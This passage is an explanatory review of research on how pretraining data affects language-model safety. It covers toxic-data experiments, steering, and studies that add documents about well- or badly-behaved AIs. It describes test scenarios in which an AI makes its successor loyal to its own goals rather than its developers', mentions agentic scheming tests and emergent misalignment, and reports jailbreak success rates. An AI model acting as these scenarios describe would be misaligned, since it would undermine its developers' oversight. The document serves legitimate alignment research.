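Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can also hurt. Experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) showed that it made models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that recognizes toxicity better is also easier to correct.

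The Harvard researchers pretrained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity, including supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the states of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table gives toxicity on a 100-point scale, where lower is better.

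| Correction | No toxic data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic data started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every correction, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference. Strong steering raised that model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65 and still left the model less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, whose loss was 2.88. Under steering, 10% toxic data worked best, and the benefit shrank at higher percentages.

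Li and colleagues explain this with the overlap between features. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions in its internal space can't all be perpendicular. If v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless topic. Moving the model's state one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units away from that topic, and the model gets worse at writing about it. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, a feature that was rare in the data had high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added more examples of it. In OLMo-1B, probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average when the model was trained with toxic data, and more attention heads specialized in toxicity. This is consistent with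 the explanation, although the average gain is small.

Toxic data alone didn't make the model safer. Without steering, optimized strings of text defeated the model 82% of the time when it was trained with toxic data and 80% when it wasn't. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%. The experiments don't show whether any of the corrections would survive further fine-tuning, which removed most of SafeLM's refusals.

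These results agree with O'Brien's distinction, since toxicity is a matter of style and takes no special knowledge. For SafeLM, they suggest that rewriting harmful text may work better than deleting it partly because the model still sees examples of harm. But Li and colleagues didn't rewrite the toxic text, so their results don't show whether rewriting it would help more than adding it unchanged.

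### Teaching a model how an AI should behave

Researchers had changed pretraining to influence model behavior before SafeLM. According to Sam and colleagues, Tomasz Korbak and others found in 2023 that, in models with about 100 million weights, using human preferences in pretraining led to lower toxicity than adding them by fine-tuning. That year, another group added toxicity labels to pretraining text so developers could later ask for text labeled "toxicity: 0". SafeLM's harmfulness tag is very similar. When Li and colleagues tested two versions of the labels, toxicity fell from 41 to about 20 on one test but barely changed on another.

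Web text contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them may learn to expect an AI to behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens.

They wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant has to choose between two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents, including news articles, lectures and stories, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The remaining questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the lesson carries over to new situations. The table shows the percentage of the time each base model chose the harmful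 action.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, even on questions without matching documents. This agrees with the SafeLM results, except that filtering alone also helped here, whereas it made SafeLM less safe. A model's choice between two actions reflects a propensity rather than knowledge, so the proposal that filtering works only on knowledge is too simple. Filtering may reduce a propensity that a model learns from descriptions, such as how AIs behave in fiction, but not one that comes from being a base model, such as its readiness to continue any text.

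The test measures which written option a model expects an AI assistant to choose. It doesn't measure whether the model would refuse a harmful request or behave well during a long task, so these percentages aren't comparable with an ASR.

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted after benign fine-tuning, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers misbehaves in unrelated situations.

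They added good examples throughout training, only in midtraining (the last 9% of training), or only in a final stage (the last 1%), and their timing results differ from the January conclusion of Sam and colleagues. In the base models, later examples had a larger effect. After post-training, the model with examples throughout chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with examples only in the final stage, which saw about a tenth as many. A developer could therefore try adding examples in a final stage to an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

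Adding the documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks from 49% to 45%, while adding them late lowered it to 47%. The largest drops, about 11 points each, were on ARC's easier school science questions (85% to 74%) and PIQA (66% to 55%) when the documents were added throughout training. Some of this may be chance, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip commonly used for AI training, and Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs.

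It is harder to explain why the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it. Li and colleagues saw the same reversal with toxic text. A model may need a clear idea of the bad behavior before post-training can suppress it.

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Developers now build assistants with a lot of reinforcement learning, which can run for a long time, as well as preference training on fixed pairs of answers. Neither Sam and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues included reinforcement learning, which might weaken what a model learned in pretraining.

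OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) offers early evidence on this, following up the hypothesis that Tice and colleagues tested. In chat, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs reportedly stayed ahead, most clearly early in reinforcement learning. In agentic tests with opportunities to scheme, they improved in some settings that the documents targeted, but not broadly. In most settings, documents about badly behaved AIs reportedly helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones, which again suggests that familiarity with the issue matters more than the example the documents set.

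A 2026 grant proposal on the research-funding platform Manifund cites the OpenAI work as evidence that the gains can fade in later post-training. Its applicants consider it an open question whether the gains survive full post-training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial fine-tuning. They plan to train models with 3 billion weights and fine-tune them on both math problems and harmful examples. The project would cost about $773,000, mostly for computing, which may be one reason nobody has yet run such a test on a large model.

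Developers can also combine pretraining-style documents with later safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows program, trained models on synthetic documents about the developer's specification of how a model should behave, after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification their documents described, and the researchers report substantially less harmful behavior by agents. The documents mainly change what a model learns from its later safety training, so they can be useful even if they do little to change the base model's behavior. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) study how robust such values are, using compassion for animals as a test case because developers' alignment training doesn't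 target it.

The SafeLM models and those of Tice and colleagues are far smaller than current assistants. Ji and colleagues found that larger models, and those with more pretraining, lost their safety faster, which they attribute to a stronger pull back toward pretrained behavior. If they are right, pretraining on safe examples should matter more as models grow. But larger models also train on more ordinary text, and it isn't known whether developers can keep the number of safe examples fixed or must increase it in proportion.

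### What developers do with their own pretraining data

By August 2025, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said publicly that they filter harmful content from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers are filtering out dangerous knowledge, which has worked in experiments, or offensive text in general, which may backfire.

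The review doesn't mention any developer that rewrites harmful text for a released model, as Maini and colleagues did for SafeLM. OpenAI and Anthropic are studying related methods in midtraining experiments, but these experiments don't show that either company uses the methods in its products. The released SafeLM models are small research models, so there is still no public record of how the full recipe performs in a widely used assistant.
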